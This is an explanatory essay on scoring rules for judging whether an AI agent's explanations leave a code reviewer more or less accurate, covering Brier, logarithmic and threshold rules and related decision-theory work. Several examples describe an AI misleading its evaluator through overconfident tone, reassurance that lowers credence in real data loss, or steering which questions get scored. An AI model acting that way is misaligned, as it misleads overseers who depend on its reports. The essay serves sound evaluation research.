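| Old test data | 3/7 | 3/4 | −0.379 |
| Faulty server | 3/7 | 0 | +0.184 |
| Total | | | −0.023 |

The numbers come from Lewis and Fallis, whose version has three murder suspects. The researcher's total Brier loss rises from 1.102 to 1.125, while the logarithmic loss on the true answer falls from 1.95 to 1.39. If she had asked only whether the cause was a timing error, her Brier loss would also have fallen, from 0.73 to 0.56. So the agent's honest message makes her more accurate under the logarithmic rule and under a one-question Brier score, but less accurate under a Brier score for the whole list.

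The problem can also recur many times in one investigation. Lewis and Fallis consider a longer list on which each false explanation starts out three times as likely as the true one. With $n$ false explanations left, the Brier loss is

$$\frac{9n(n+1)}{(3n+1)^2}.$$

This is 1.03 for ten false explanations, 1.08 for three and 1.125 for one. If an agent ruled out ten false explanations in ten honest messages, each of the first nine messages would have a negative gain. Only the last, which leaves just the truth on the list, would have a positive one. Lewis and Fallis find this unacceptable because much of science consists of eliminating false hypotheses, and scientists rarely eliminate all of them.

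Changing to another familiar rule doesn't necessarily help if the researcher still scores each explanation as a separate yes-or-no question and adds up the losses. Lewis and Fallis prove that any such rule will penalize some eliminations if it is strictly proper, is continuous and treats truth and falsehood symmetrically. To see why, let $f(q)$ be the loss for a credence of $q$ in a false claim. Someone with a credence of one half must expect a lower loss from staying there than from becoming certain, so

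$$2f(1/2) < f(0)+f(1).$$

That means she scores better by splitting her credence between two false explanations than by putting all of it on one. By continuity, this still holds if she also gives the true explanation a very small credence, so eliminating one of the two falsehoods raises her loss. In Lewis and Fallis's example for the logarithmic rule, moving from credences of (1/13, 6/13, 6/13) to (1/7, 6/7, 0), with the true explanation listed first, raises the total loss over three yes-or-no questions from 3.80 to 3.89.

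If the researcher chose the question "is it a timing error?" in advance, it's fine to score only the evaluator's credence in that explanation. But with the Brier formula, it's a mistake to wait for the answer and then score only her credence in the true explanation, because if she knew about this plan, she could lower her expected loss by misreporting. With credences of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, she would expect a loss of 0.352 if she reported them honestly and 0.343 if she reported about 0.71, 0.14 and 0.14. Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved in 1966 that only the logarithmic rule avoids this problem. With three or more answers, the logarithmic rule and its multiples are the only strictly proper rules that depend smoothly on the credence in the true answer and on nothing else. McCutcheon explains this result in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* and shows that it holds even without assuming smoothness.

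When the Brier rule is used on a whole list, the effect in the example is small. With three explanations, if the evaluator considers the two false ones equally likely, it occurs only when her credence in the true one starts below about 0.155. It also tends to disappear in averages. Suppose her credences match the frequencies, so that when the server is ruled out, the cause is a timing error in a quarter of cases and old test data in the rest. The gain is −0.02 in the first kind of case and +0.41 in the second, for an average of +0.30. But a researcher who deliberately picks cases in which evaluators lean the wrong way, perhaps to test whether an AI can correct them, can't rely on averaging to remove the effect.

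### Is the Brier result really a mistake?

Some philosophers, including Park in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, defend the Brier rule here. Park agrees that evidence should improve a person's credences if it raises her credence in the truth at least as much as in any falsehood. But he argues that Lewis and Fallis assume without enough justification that "as much" refers to ratios, when it could refer to differences. In the example, both surviving credences rise by the same factor of 1.75, but the true one rises by 0.11 and the false one by 0.32. Measured by differences, the logs raised credence in a falsehood more than credence in the truth, so there is no reason to expect an improvement.

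Park proves that the Brier rule always respects the principle when it is stated in terms of differences. Let a person's credences change from $s_i$ to $r_i$, let $\delta_i=r_i-s_i$, and let answer $k$ be true. Then

$$\text{Brier gain}=\Big(\delta_k-\sum_i\delta_i r_i\Big)+\Big(\delta_k-\sum_i\delta_i s_i\Big).$$

Each sum is an average of the changes, weighted by either the new or the old credences. If the true answer had the largest change, neither average can exceed that change, so the gain can't be negative.

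Park's positive argument for differences is that it should matter how specific the truth is. In his example, a lottery will go ahead only if a drawn card is a heart, and your ticket would then have a one in 100 chance of winning. You learn that the card isn't black. This doubles your credence in the true proposition, "heart, and my ticket wins", from 0.0025 to 0.005. It also doubles your credence in two false ones, "heart, and my ticket loses" and "diamond", to about one half each. Park doubts that you are clearly better off. Your Brier loss rises from 1.37 to 1.49, whereas if the ticket had an even chance of winning, the loss would fall from 1.09 to 0.88.

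This is a reasonable defense of the Brier rule, but it doesn't give a reason to penalize the agent in the payment example. To raise both surviving credences by the same amount, the evaluator would have to end up at 5/14 for the timing error and 9/14 for the test data. She would then be treating the server logs as evidence for one over the other, which they aren't. An evaluator who reasons well will therefore not meet Park's condition whenever she leans toward one of the surviving falsehoods. Park also proves a result more useful to a researcher, which is that any strictly proper rule that treats the answers alike will count the elimination as an improvement if she considers the surviving explanations equally likely.

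Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, replies more directly that the evaluator really has become less accurate. Accuracy requires low credence in falsehoods as well as high credence in truths, and her credence in one falsehood is now 3/4. This makes some practical sense. At 3/7 she might have checked both the data and the server, but at 3/4 she may spend the afternoon replacing good test data.

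McCutcheon objects to scores that depend on how someone divides credence among the false answers. Someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a credence of 0.7. Amy gives 0.1 to "tails, then a six" and 0.2 to "tails, then another number", while Beatrice gives 0.15 to each. The coin lands heads. Amy's Brier loss is 0.140 and Beatrice's is 0.135, although they agreed about the coin. An AI that had persuaded Amy to adopt Beatrice's credences would get a small credit for changing her mind about a die roll that never happened.

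Dunn's reply seems right about the evaluator's state of mind but less convincing about the agent. The evaluator may be more likely to waste her afternoon, but that is because of what she believed about the test data before the agent wrote anything. The logarithmic score on the true answer is better for crediting a single message that rules out an explanation. Its main weakness is that it doesn't depend on how wrong the other answers are.

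### Answers that are wrong but close

Philosophers call closeness to the truth "verisimilitude". Someone who thinks the solar system has seven planets is less wrong than someone who thinks it has one. In a code review, an evaluator who finds the faulty component but misjudges which invoices it affects is closer to the truth than one who is wrong about both.

Dunn uses closeness to show that ruling out a falsehood can do serious harm. His case involves three true claims and could arise in a code review where some tests have failed. The claims are that the tests ran on the new code, that the fix is correct, and that it is complete. The evaluator's credence is 0.2 in the first claim and about 0.81 in each of the others. The failures have a cause unrelated to the fix. The agent proves to her that the tests ran on the new code. She already believed that if they had, the fix was almost certainly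 bad, so her credences that it is correct and that it is complete both fall to 0.03.

The logarithmic rule shows a gain of 1.6 when applied to her credence in the full true answer (all three claims together), because that credence rose about fivefold from a tiny starting value. But her Brier loss on the three separate claims rose from 0.72 to 1.88, because the one truth the agent told her left her nearly certain of two falsehoods. Researchers who want to detect true but misleading statements will need to score the claims separately.

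A list of complete answers can hide a change like this entirely. Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether a fault is in the new code and whether it affects only foreign-currency invoices. Both are true, and an explanation changes her credences as follows:

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New code, foreign currency only (true) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| New code, all invoices | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Old code, foreign currency only | 0.2 | 0.2 |
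| Old code, all invoices | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The explanation has swapped her credence in a half-right answer with her credence in a completely wrong one. If the researcher scores the four answers, the Brier loss and the logarithmic loss both stay the same, because the swap only exchanges credences between two false answers. But her credence that the fault is in the new code has fallen from 0.7 to 0.3. If the researcher scores the two simple questions instead, the Brier loss rises from 0.45 to 0.85.

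Dunn proposes scoring individual propositions and giving most weight to the ones that matter to the people involved, usually simple ones such as "the fault is in the new code". Scoring every proposition that can be formed from the four answers, and counting them all equally, would not capture closeness to the truth. "New code, all invoices" agrees with the truth about some of these propositions, such as "the fault is in the new code", but "old code, all invoices" agrees with it about exactly as many, though they are odd ones such as "it is in the new code if and only if it affects only foreign currency".

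The same approach works for ordered answers, such as the grades in Douven's example, and avoids the improper rules that Douven considered. A researcher can apply the ordinary Brier rule to the propositions "below an A" and "below a B" and add the two losses. Suppose David's credences in A, B and C are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and Frank's are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If the student gets a C, David's total loss is 0.37 and Frank's is 0.45. The total is still strictly proper for their credences in those two propositions. For bugs that could be harmless, minor or severe, the corresponding propositions are "not harmless" and "severe".

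Oddie argues in *What Accuracy Could Not Be* that this cannot fully work. According to a principle he calls Proximity, a person who spreads her credence over several answers and then moves all of it to the one closest to the truth should not become less accurate. Oddie argues that strictly proper rules of the usual additive kind violate this principle no matter how one weights the propositions.

In the invoice example, an evaluator might divide her credence equally among the three false answers and then become certain of "new code, all invoices". She is now right about the component but completely wrong about which invoices it affects. Her Brier loss on the two simple questions rises from 0.89 to 1, so Proximity fails. But Dunn thinks Proximity is wrong in cases like this, because the evaluator has become certain of a false answer.

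Schoenfield (2022), in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, also finds Oddie's principle too strong. Suppose there are three planets. One person is certain that there are four, and another is split evenly between two and four. Both put all their credence one planet away from the truth, so they are equally close. Proximity implies that the person who is certain is at least as accurate, so the second person can get no credit for spreading her credence more evenly.

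Schoenfield replaces it with a principle about swaps. If two people's credences differ only in being swapped between two answers, the person who gives the larger credence to the answer closer to the truth is more accurate. The principle applies only when the more distant answer is wrong about everything the closer one gets wrong, and about something else too. She shows that a strictly proper measure based on the Brier score can satisfy it. The invoice table contains such a swap, and scoring the two simple questions rightly counted it as a loss.

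Her weaker principle is probably enough for judging an AI's influence. Researchers want to notice when an explanation moves an evaluator from a half-right answer to a completely wrong one. It's much less clear that an AI should get credit for making the evaluator certain of the half-right answer.

Scoring claims separately still leaves some odd results. Lewis and Fallis describe a case in which someone is certain of one true claim and has credences of 2/3 and 1/3 in two false ones. When she learns that the second false claim is false, her credence in the first rises to 3/4. Her credence has moved toward answers closer to the truth, yet her total Brier loss on the three claims rises from 80/144 to 81/144.

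### The same facts in different words

If some propositions have to count more than others, a researcher's wording of the questions can decide the result. Dunn illustrates this with a forecaster asked about rain and wind, and the same numbers can be applied to a review in which two tests have failed. Suppose the agent's change caused both failures. The evaluator's credences are 0.1 that the change caused both, 0.3 that it caused only the first, 0.3 only the second, and 0.3 neither. The agent honestly shows her that the change caused at least one failure, so her credences become 1/7, 3/7, 3/7 and 0.

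| What the researcher scores | Brier gain | Logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| "The change caused the first failure" and "the change caused the second" | +0.35 | +0.71 |
| The list of four answers (for the logarithmic rule, the true one only) | −0.02 | +0.36 |
| "The change caused both failures or neither" | −0.37 | −1.03 |

Her credence in each claim has risen from 0.4 to 0.57, but her credence in "both or neither" has fallen from 0.4 to 0.14. A single change of mind produced all these shifts, and it counts as an improvement or a setback depending on which proposition is scored.

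The philosopher David Miller raised a more general version of this problem in the 1970s. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. The forecast "cold, rainy and windy" contains one mistake, and "cold, dry and still" contains three. But the weather can also be described by whether it is hot, whether it is "hot if and only if rainy" and whether it is "hot if and only if windy". In those terms, the first forecast is wrong on all three points, and the second is wrong only about the heat. Both vocabularies can express the same facts, so which forecast has fewer mistakes depends on the vocabulary chosen. Branden Fitelson later raised a similar objection to Joyce's argument that accuracy requires credences to obey the laws of probability.

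Dunn answers that the interests of the person, or of whoever is scoring her, determine which propositions matter. In the review, she has to fix each failure, so she needs to know whether the change caused the first and whether it caused the second. "Both or neither" would matter more if she were deciding whether to look for a single shared cause. On this view, a measured gain is always a gain in accuracy about particular questions, and two companies with different interests could correctly reach opposite results about the same explanation. A more ambitious answer is that "rainy" is a natural property and "hot if and only if rainy" is an artificial one. This may be true, but it's hard to turn into a general rule.

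Even if everyone agrees on the questions, combining them can change the result. McCutcheon compares two people who predict rain in New York and Tokyo and treat rain in one city as independent of rain in the other. One gives each city a probability of 1/2. The other gives New York 1/3 and Tokyo 4/5. It rains in both. These could be one evaluator's credences in two true claims about a code change, before and after an explanation. If the researcher scores the claims separately, the evaluator's Brier loss falls from 0.500 to 0.484. If they are scored as one question with four answers (both, only the first, only the second, neither), the loss rises from 0.750 to 0.844.

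The logarithmic rule gives a gain of 0.06 either way, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. McCutcheon counts this as a major advantage. It also saves a lot of work. Scoring a forecast for a 64-player knockout tournament by the Brier rule would require a probability for each of the $2^{63}$ possible sets of results. With the logarithmic rule, the forecaster can give probabilities for each match after learning who won the previous round, and the losses on the 63 matches add up to the loss on the whole tournament. But the losses only add up this way if each new question takes the earlier answers into account. The logarithmic rule doesn't remove the problem with "both or neither", where the researcher asked a different question and left out the rest.

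### Choosing the set in practice

A researcher should fix the set of propositions to score before the AI writes its explanation, because otherwise it's too easy to add claims that change the result. In the rounding example, the total Brier gain over all four propositions was −0.12. Suppose the agent also mentions, truthfully, that the new function has eleven lines, and the evaluator's credence in this rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Including this proposition adds 0.24 and brings the total to +0.12. Lewis and Fallis mention a related objection by Brian Talbot, that enough barely accurate credences would outweigh a few very accurate ones. They avoid it by considering one inquiry at a time, with a particular set of propositions that the person wants to know about. For a code review, this could be a list of the questions that must have good answers before anyone deploys the change. Fixing the list early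 also makes it harder for an AI to steer the questions toward subjects where it will score well.

The set should include claims that the AI did not raise. The agent's explanation looked excellent on the rounding fix and the tests, which it described in detail. Only the questions about other services and deployment revealed the problem. Engineers who haven't read the explanation could write the list, perhaps from a record of what has gone wrong after earlier changes. The questions themselves may help the evaluator. If a researcher asks whether any other service depends on the old rounding, she may go and look. Asking everyone the same questions in every condition, including several about dangers that don't exist, makes it harder to guess which ones matter.

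The set should also avoid counting one fact twice. If the list contains both "the new tests run the corrected code" and a paraphrase of it, the paraphrase adds another 0.21 to the total Brier gain and turns −0.12 into +0.09. Paraphrases are easy to remove, but partial overlap is harder to spot. In the example of the two failed tests, the agent provided one piece of information, that the change had caused at least one of the failures. This raised the evaluator's credence in both claims, so scoring them separately produced a logarithmic gain of 0.71. If the researcher instead asks about the first failure, and then how likely the second claim is if the first is true, the evaluator's answer to the first question rises from 0.4 to 0.57 and her answer to the second stays at 0.25. The total gain is then 0.36, which equals the gain on the full true answer. This method does not work with the Brier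 rule. Researchers who use that rule should publish the gain on each claim as well as the total, so that readers can see whether a positive total comes from several improvements or from one improvement counted several times.

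## Weighting accuracy by the decision the evaluator has to make

Suppose the evaluator deploys a code change only if her credence that it is safe exceeds 0.95, and she is reviewing a change that is safe. An explanation that raises her credence from 0.60 to 0.90 reduces her Brier loss by 0.15, but she still rejects the change. An explanation that raises her credence from 0.94 to 0.96 reduces her Brier loss by only 0.002, but she now deploys. The Brier rule gives the first explanation 75 times as much credit as the second, and the logarithmic rule gives it 19 times as much, although only the second changed her decision.

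The figure of 0.95 is her decision threshold, the credence above which she deploys a change and below which she rejects it. It depends on how much each possible mistake would cost. If deploying an unsafe change costs the company 19 times as much as rejecting a safe one, she should deploy only when she thinks the change is more than 19 times as likely to be safe as unsafe, which means a credence above 0.95.

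### Building a scoring rule from a decision

Levinstein shows how to turn a decision like this into a scoring rule. In his example, Alice is deciding whether to take an umbrella, and her losses are as follows:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 1 | 2 |
| Leave it at home | 4 | 0 |

If her credence in rain is $x$, she expects to lose $x+2(1-x)=2-x$ with the umbrella and $4x$ without it, so she takes it if $x$ is above 2/5. When it rains she loses at least 1 whatever she does, so that 1 can't affect her choice. Subtracting it leaves a loss of 3 for getting wet and 2 for carrying the umbrella when it's dry. Dividing both by their sum gives 3/5 and 2/5, and the second is also her threshold.

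The same steps work for any choice between two actions. Let $q$ be the threshold for acting as if a proposition is true. The loss for a credence of $x$ is then

$$\text{if true: }\begin{cases}1-q & x\le q\\ 0 & x>q\end{cases}\qquad\quad \text{if false: }\begin{cases}0 & x\le q\\ q & x>q\end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 0.95, the evaluator loses 0.05 for rejecting a safe change and 0.95 for deploying an unsafe one. The explanation that moved her from 0.60 to 0.90 has a gain of zero, and the one that moved her from 0.94 to 0.96 has a gain of 0.05. If the change had been unsafe, the second explanation would have had a gain of −0.95.

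This threshold rule is proper but not strictly proper. Someone whose credence is $x$ expects a loss of $x(1-q)$ from reporting any credence at or below the threshold $q$, and $(1-x)q$ from reporting any credence above it. The first minus the second is $x-q$, so if her credence is above the threshold, she minimizes her expected loss by reporting any credence above it. For example, if the threshold is below 96%, someone who is 96% sure expects the same loss whether she reports 96% or 100%.

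As a result, the rule penalizes overconfidence only when it changes a decision. In the earlier example, seven of ten claims were true, and an AI's confident tone moved the evaluator from 0.7 to certainty on all ten. With a threshold of 0.95, that shift raises her average loss from 0.035 to 0.285. With a threshold of 0.6, her average loss stays at 0.18 because she would have acted on all ten claims anyway.

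The threshold rule also gives all the credit to whichever message takes the evaluator across the threshold. At a credence of 0.60, she will deploy only after seeing evidence that is nearly 13 times as likely if the change is safe as if it is unsafe. At 0.90, the evidence needs to be only about twice as likely. If the two explanations in the opening example had been stages of one conversation, the first would have done the most to persuade her but received no credit. A researcher who is certain that the evaluator will make one decision, with no more evidence to come, can ignore this. But people usually keep their beliefs and use them again, often for decisions nobody foresaw.

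### Averaging over possible decisions

The evaluator may not know which decision she will face. Levinstein gives an example with two possible thresholds, which could stand for two kinds of release. She is equally likely to be deciding on a release to a few volunteers, with a threshold of 1/2, or to every customer, with a threshold of 2/3. The stakes, meaning the sum of the losses from the two possible mistakes, are 1 for the volunteers and 15 for the customers.

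A threshold's importance is the chance that she faces it multiplied by the stakes if she does. Here it is 0.5 for the first threshold and 7.5 for the second. Suppose the change is safe. Raising her credence from 0.4 to 0.6 takes her past the first threshold, for an expected gain of $(1-1/2)\times0.5=0.25$. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 is a smaller increase, but it takes her past the second threshold, for an expected gain of $(1-2/3)\times7.5=2.5$, which is ten times as large.

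If the threshold could be any number from 0 to 1, an importance function $m(q)$ replaces the list, and integrals replace the sums. A credence of $x$ in a true proposition leads to a mistake at every threshold above $x$, and a credence of $x$ in a false one leads to a mistake at every threshold below it. The expected losses are therefore

$$g_1(x)=\int_x^1(1-q)\,m(q)\,dq \quad\text{if true},\qquad g_0(x)=\int_0^x q\,m(q)\,dq\quad\text{if false}.$$

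It is easy to check that this is a proper scoring rule. Suppose that a person with credence $x$ considers acting on a higher credence $y$. The two credences lead to different actions only at thresholds between $x$ and $y$, and at each of those she expects $y$ to cost her $q-x$ more. The total extra loss is

$$\int_x^y (q-x)\,m(q)\,dq.$$

This can't be negative, and it is positive if $m$ is positive over some range between $x$ and $y$. The argument for a lower credence is the same. So if every threshold has some importance, the rule is strictly proper.

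The converse also holds. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, proved that a single method of comparing forecasters covers all proper scoring rules and all simple choices between two actions. Levinstein explains that, apart from some uninteresting exceptions, every proper rule comes from some importance function. A researcher who chooses the Brier rule because it is familiar therefore also chooses a set of weights for decisions, perhaps without knowing it.

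### Which decisions suit which rule

A constant $m$ gives the Brier rule. If $m(q)=2$, then $g_1(x)=(1-x)^2$ and $g_0(x)=x^2$, and the extra loss from acting on $y$ is $(y-x)^2$. As an example of a decision that fits this rule, Levinstein gives a bet that pays $2 if a proposition is true, at a price drawn at random between $0 and $2.

For the logarithmic rule, $m(q)=1/(q(1-q))$. One factor cancels in each integral, leaving

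$$g_1(x)=\int_x^1\frac{dq}{q}=-\ln x,\qquad g_0(x)=\int_0^x\frac{dq}{1-q}=-\ln(1-x).$$

The spherical rule comes from $m(q)=1/(q^2+(1-q)^2)^{3/2}$, which is largest at one half. The three functions give these weights to different thresholds, compared with a threshold of 0.5:

| Threshold | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.48 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
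| 0.99 | 1 | 25 | 0.36 |

Levinstein thinks the spherical rule roughly fits his beliefs about rain, since decisions about umbrellas and picnics mostly depend on whether rain is more likely than not. Something closer to the logarithmic rule is better for his belief about whether his house will burn down this year, because a credence of 0.01 would lead him to spend much more on insurance than a credence of 0.0001. But even that rule stops fitting at very small probabilities, since he would act the same way at one in a million as at one in ten million.

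The importance function also explains what is wrong with the linear rule. Differentiating the two integrals shows that the loss on truths and the loss on falsehoods each determine $m$. For the linear rule, the loss on truths gives $m(q)=1/(1-q)$ and the loss on falsehoods gives $m(q)=1/q$. Because these differ, no collection of decisions could produce the rule. Joyce's lopsided rule keeps the linear loss for truths but has a steeper one for falsehoods, so that $m(q)=1/(1-q)$ for both. This gives a threshold of 0.95 about 19 times the weight of a threshold of 0.05, which is reasonable for an evaluator who needs to be nearly certain before she deploys, as long as the researcher reverses the weights when asking about "unsafe" instead of "safe".

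These results also show how heavily to penalize the explanation that lowered the second evaluator's credence in a real dependency from 0.10 to 0.02. Suppose he could search the other services for uses of the old rounding, which takes an hour, and a missed dependency would take 20 hours to repair. The search is worthwhile if his credence in a dependency is above 0.05. He would have searched at 0.10 but doesn't at 0.02, so the company loses a net 19 hours because of the explanation. If nobody could search, and every other decision had a much higher threshold, the same drop would have done no harm.

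A researcher can design her own scoring rule instead of using a named one. If the threshold for deployment is somewhere from 0.90 to 0.99, she can give that range a constant importance and everything else almost none. Moving from 0.60 to 0.90 then barely raises the evaluator's score, while moving from 0.94 to 0.96 raises it by about a fifth of what crossing the entire range would. The small importance outside the range keeps the rule strictly proper. But most changes in credence hardly affect the score, so the researcher will probably need many more evaluators to distinguish a real gain from noise.

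### Weights for several propositions

Importance also differs between propositions. Levinstein gives each proposition its own importance function and adds up the losses to get a total score. People are much more likely to bet on rain than on whether the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand, so the belief about rain counts for more.

Suppose an agent proposes a database migration. Its explanation raises the evaluator's credence in each of nine true claims about minor matters, such as column names, from 0.6 to 0.9. The migration will also delete records that the company still needs. The evaluator suspected this, but the agent's reassurance lowers her credence in it from 0.7 to 0.4. Each minor claim has a Brier gain of 0.15, and the crucial one has a gain of −0.27. With equal weights of 1, the total is $9\times0.15-0.27=+1.08$. If the crucial claim instead has a weight of 10, the total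 is $1.35-2.70=-1.35$. The total is negative whenever that weight is above 5.

Multiplying a Brier loss by 10 is still a crude way to represent high stakes. If lost records would be a disaster, the evaluator should stop the migration even at a credence of 0.05, so she would stop it at both 0.7 and 0.4. A later drop from 0.10 to 0.02 would add less Brier loss, 0.15, but would lead her to run the migration. A disastrous outcome raises the stakes and also moves the threshold toward 0 or 1, but the multiplier accounts only for the higher stakes.

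To assign the weights, one has to know which proposition a decision depends on. Levinstein identifies it by grouping together all the circumstances in which an action would be better than the alternative. If Alice would want her umbrella in rain or snow, taking it is a bet on "rain or snow", not on either one separately. By this method, deploying the rounding change is a bet on "safe to deploy" alone. The claim about the tests matters separately only if another decision depends on it, such as whether to write more tests. The practical reason to score a supporting claim is therefore that the evaluator may act differently because of it.

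The method isn't completely precise, because the answer depends on how finely Alice divides the possibilities. If she would leave the umbrella at home in very light rain, taking it is really a bet on heavier rain. Levinstein has no general solution, but he leans toward the finest division the person can manage.

Researchers should avoid weights that depend on what turns out to be true. Levinstein (2018), in *An objection of varying importance to epistemic utility theory*, points out that how much a proposition matters often depends on what else is true, and argues that ordinary accuracy measures become improper if their weights vary in this way. Suppose a researcher counts a belief about dependencies ten times as much if a dependency turns out to exist. An evaluator who is 90% sure that there is no dependency would then minimize her expected Brier loss by reporting that she is only 47% sure.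 The researcher can account for the greater harm of a missed dependency by giving more weight to high thresholds for "no dependency", which leaves honest reporting optimal. If a question matters only when a dependency exists, the researcher can ask, "If there is a dependency, how likely is it to corrupt data?" and score the answer only when there is one.

### Requiring an improvement at every threshold

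A more demanding test, which avoids choosing weights, would count an AI's influence as an improvement only if it helped, or at least did no harm, at every possible threshold. For one credence in one true proposition, this test adds nothing, since a rise in the credence can only turn wrong decisions into right ones. But the agent's explanation of the rounding change fails the test if all four propositions count equally. The total gain is +0.45 at a threshold of 0.55, −0.95 at 0.65, −0.25 at 0.75, +0.15 at 0.85 and zero at 0.95. Whether the explanation helped therefore depends on which decisions the evaluator has to make, and failing the test doesn't show that it was bad.

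The requirement is old in statistics. David Blackwell called one source of information more informative than another if an ideal user would do at least as well with it as with the other in every decision. This definition clearly ranks some pairs of sources. For example, Levinstein compares two forecasters whose probabilities Alice trusts completely. Carol always says 0.8 or 0.2, and Bob always says 0.6 or 0.4. Every strictly proper rule ranks Carol higher.

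Other pairs have no ranking. Suppose an evaluator starts at 0.5 and can consult one of two AI assistants, both of which she knows exactly how far to trust. The first always gives a partial indication, which moves her to 0.75 or 0.25. The second gives a conclusive proof one time in five and is otherwise no help. These are Levinstein's numbers for two ways of learning about a baseball game. Her expected Brier loss is lower with the partial indications, at 0.1875 against 0.2. Her expected logarithmic loss is slightly lower with the occasional proofs, at about 0.55 against 0.56. Her expected losses at particular thresholds show why:

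| Threshold | No assistant | Partial indication every time | Proof one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.200 |
| 0.7 | 0.150 | 0.125 | 0.120 |
| 0.95 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.020 |

The partial indications are better for thresholds between about 0.31 and 0.69, and the proofs are better for all others. An evaluator who deploys only when her probability is above 0.95 gets no benefit from the partial indications, because they never raise it above 0.75.

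In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) use Blackwell's ordering to compare AI systems that assist people. They test whether the ordering holds with "V-shaped" scoring rules, which are threshold rules on a different scale. The name describes the graph of the decision-maker's best expected payoff against her credence. The graph is lowest at the threshold, where she is indifferent between the two actions, and rises in a straight line on each side. If one source does at least as well as another under all the V-shaped rules, it does at least as well in every decision.

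The researchers applied the test to five image models that look for signs of heart problems in chest X-rays, to measure how much each could add to the radiologists' written reports. Blood tests supplied the true answers. The models differed only slightly by Brier score, but the same model came first and the same model came last at every threshold tested, in steps of 0.01. A hospital could therefore choose between those two without agreeing on how serious a missed diagnosis is. However, the comparison assumes an ideal user, and doctors might still make worse decisions with the better model.

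Blackwell's ordering is too strict to be the only test of an AI's influence. If a message helps with many ordinary decisions but does slight harm at a threshold nobody will use, the ordering can't rank it as better or worse than no message. Judging an AI by its worst gain over all thresholds is also too strict. Uncertain evidence changes no decision when the threshold is close enough to 0 or 1, so almost any useful but inconclusive message has a worst gain of zero or less. It makes more sense to require an improvement only over the range of thresholds that could plausibly matter. If everyone agrees that the threshold for deployment is at least 0.8, the assistant that occasionally gives proofs is better, and they don't have to settle whether the threshold is 0.9 or 0.95.

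### What AI assistance is worth in a decision

The same theory can separate the information that an AI provides from what people do with it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) measures explanations by how much they improve a decision. In one example, a doctor is considering a biopsy, which has a value of 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. Doing nothing has a value of $\epsilon$, between 0 and 1. The doctor should do the biopsy if she thinks the probability of disease is above $\epsilon$. This is the threshold rule again, since missing the disease loses $1-\epsilon$ and a needless biopsy loses $\epsilon$.

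They also prove that an explanation computed only from the case and the AI's prediction has no value to an ideal reasoner who already has both, because she could have worked out everything in it herself. An explanation derived from the code in front of a code reviewer can therefore help her only because reading code is hard and her time is limited. The benefit depends on how real people read the explanation, so a researcher can't calculate it from the explanation alone.

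Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give an exact formula for the difference between ideal and actual use. For a family of losses that includes the Brier and logarithmic rules,

$$\text{gain from the AI}=\text{value of its new information}-\text{loss from misusing it}.$$

The gain is relative to the best the person could have done with her own information, and the first term assumes she uses the AI's information perfectly. The second term is the average penalty for the difference between her credence and the ideal one. For the Brier rule, this is the average squared difference between the two. In terms of thresholds, the second term adds up the decisions she gets wrong because a threshold lies between her credence and the ideal one.

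Their medical example shows how large both terms can be. A disease affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. Given the doctor's flag alone, a patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If the AI also flags the patient, and its errors are independent of the doctor's, the chance is 83.1%. With a treatment threshold of 50%, neither flag would be enough alone, so all the value comes from combining them. But if the AI only repeats a judgment based on the same evidence the doctor used, the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who assumes the flags are independent will then put it at 83.1% and treat patients who are nearly all healthy.

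Experiments by Guo, Wu and colleagues suggest that people often fail to use helpful information from an AI when making decisions. They asked 421 people to estimate house prices before and after seeing an AI's prediction. Two AI models had nearly equal accuracy, but one used two features whose meaning the researchers had hidden from participants, so it could add more to their judgment. Overall, people's errors fell by 6.24 percentage points with that model and by 5.96 with the other, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without any explanation, people improved slightly more with the less informative model. The more informative model led to clearly greater improvement, 6.94 points compared with 5.31, only when the explanation highlighted where the AI had information that people tended to miss.

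They found a larger gap when they reanalyzed a study in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. They used the Brier score to calculate how much an ideal reasoner could learn from each set of judgments. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information, people's unaided judgments about 15%, and their judgments after seeing the AI's predictions about 30%. An AI can therefore be accurate without making its evaluator much more accurate. Levinstein describes the opposite case, in which Bob is always certain of the wrong answer and Alice, who knows this, becomes perfectly accurate by asking him.

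### Who sets the weights

Since the weights can reverse a verdict, it matters who chooses them. The people who will bear the consequences have a better claim to set the weights than the person reviewing the code. Levinstein's theory is about a person judging beliefs by the decisions she herself expects to face, which suggests letting the evaluator choose, but her interests may differ from those of the people affected. A reviewer may want above all to avoid blame for an outage, while her company may lose more from delays than she does, and customers with wrong invoices have interests of their own. The AI's developer has the weakest claim, because it could choose weights that favor its own product.

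A single evaluator may need more than one threshold. Guo, Wu and colleagues give the example of doctors, who judge missed diagnoses differently in younger and older patients. A researcher could use a separate threshold for each group, as long as the group is known before anyone scores the answers.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, add that if a study asks people only to deploy or reject a change, the researcher has to tell them the penalty for each mistake and score them by those same penalties. Otherwise, one reviewer may seem cautious and another careless only because they assumed different penalties. Of 39 recent studies that claimed to find flaws in AI-assisted decisions, only 10 had given participants enough information to support the claim.

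Asking for credences makes this easier. A researcher who pays participants according to a strictly proper rule can later score their answers with a different proper rule. One set of answers can therefore serve a company with a threshold of 0.8 and another with a threshold of 0.99. The researcher can also publish the weight at which the result changes sign. In the migration example, readers who think the lost records matter more than five times as much as a column name can see that the explanation did more harm than good.

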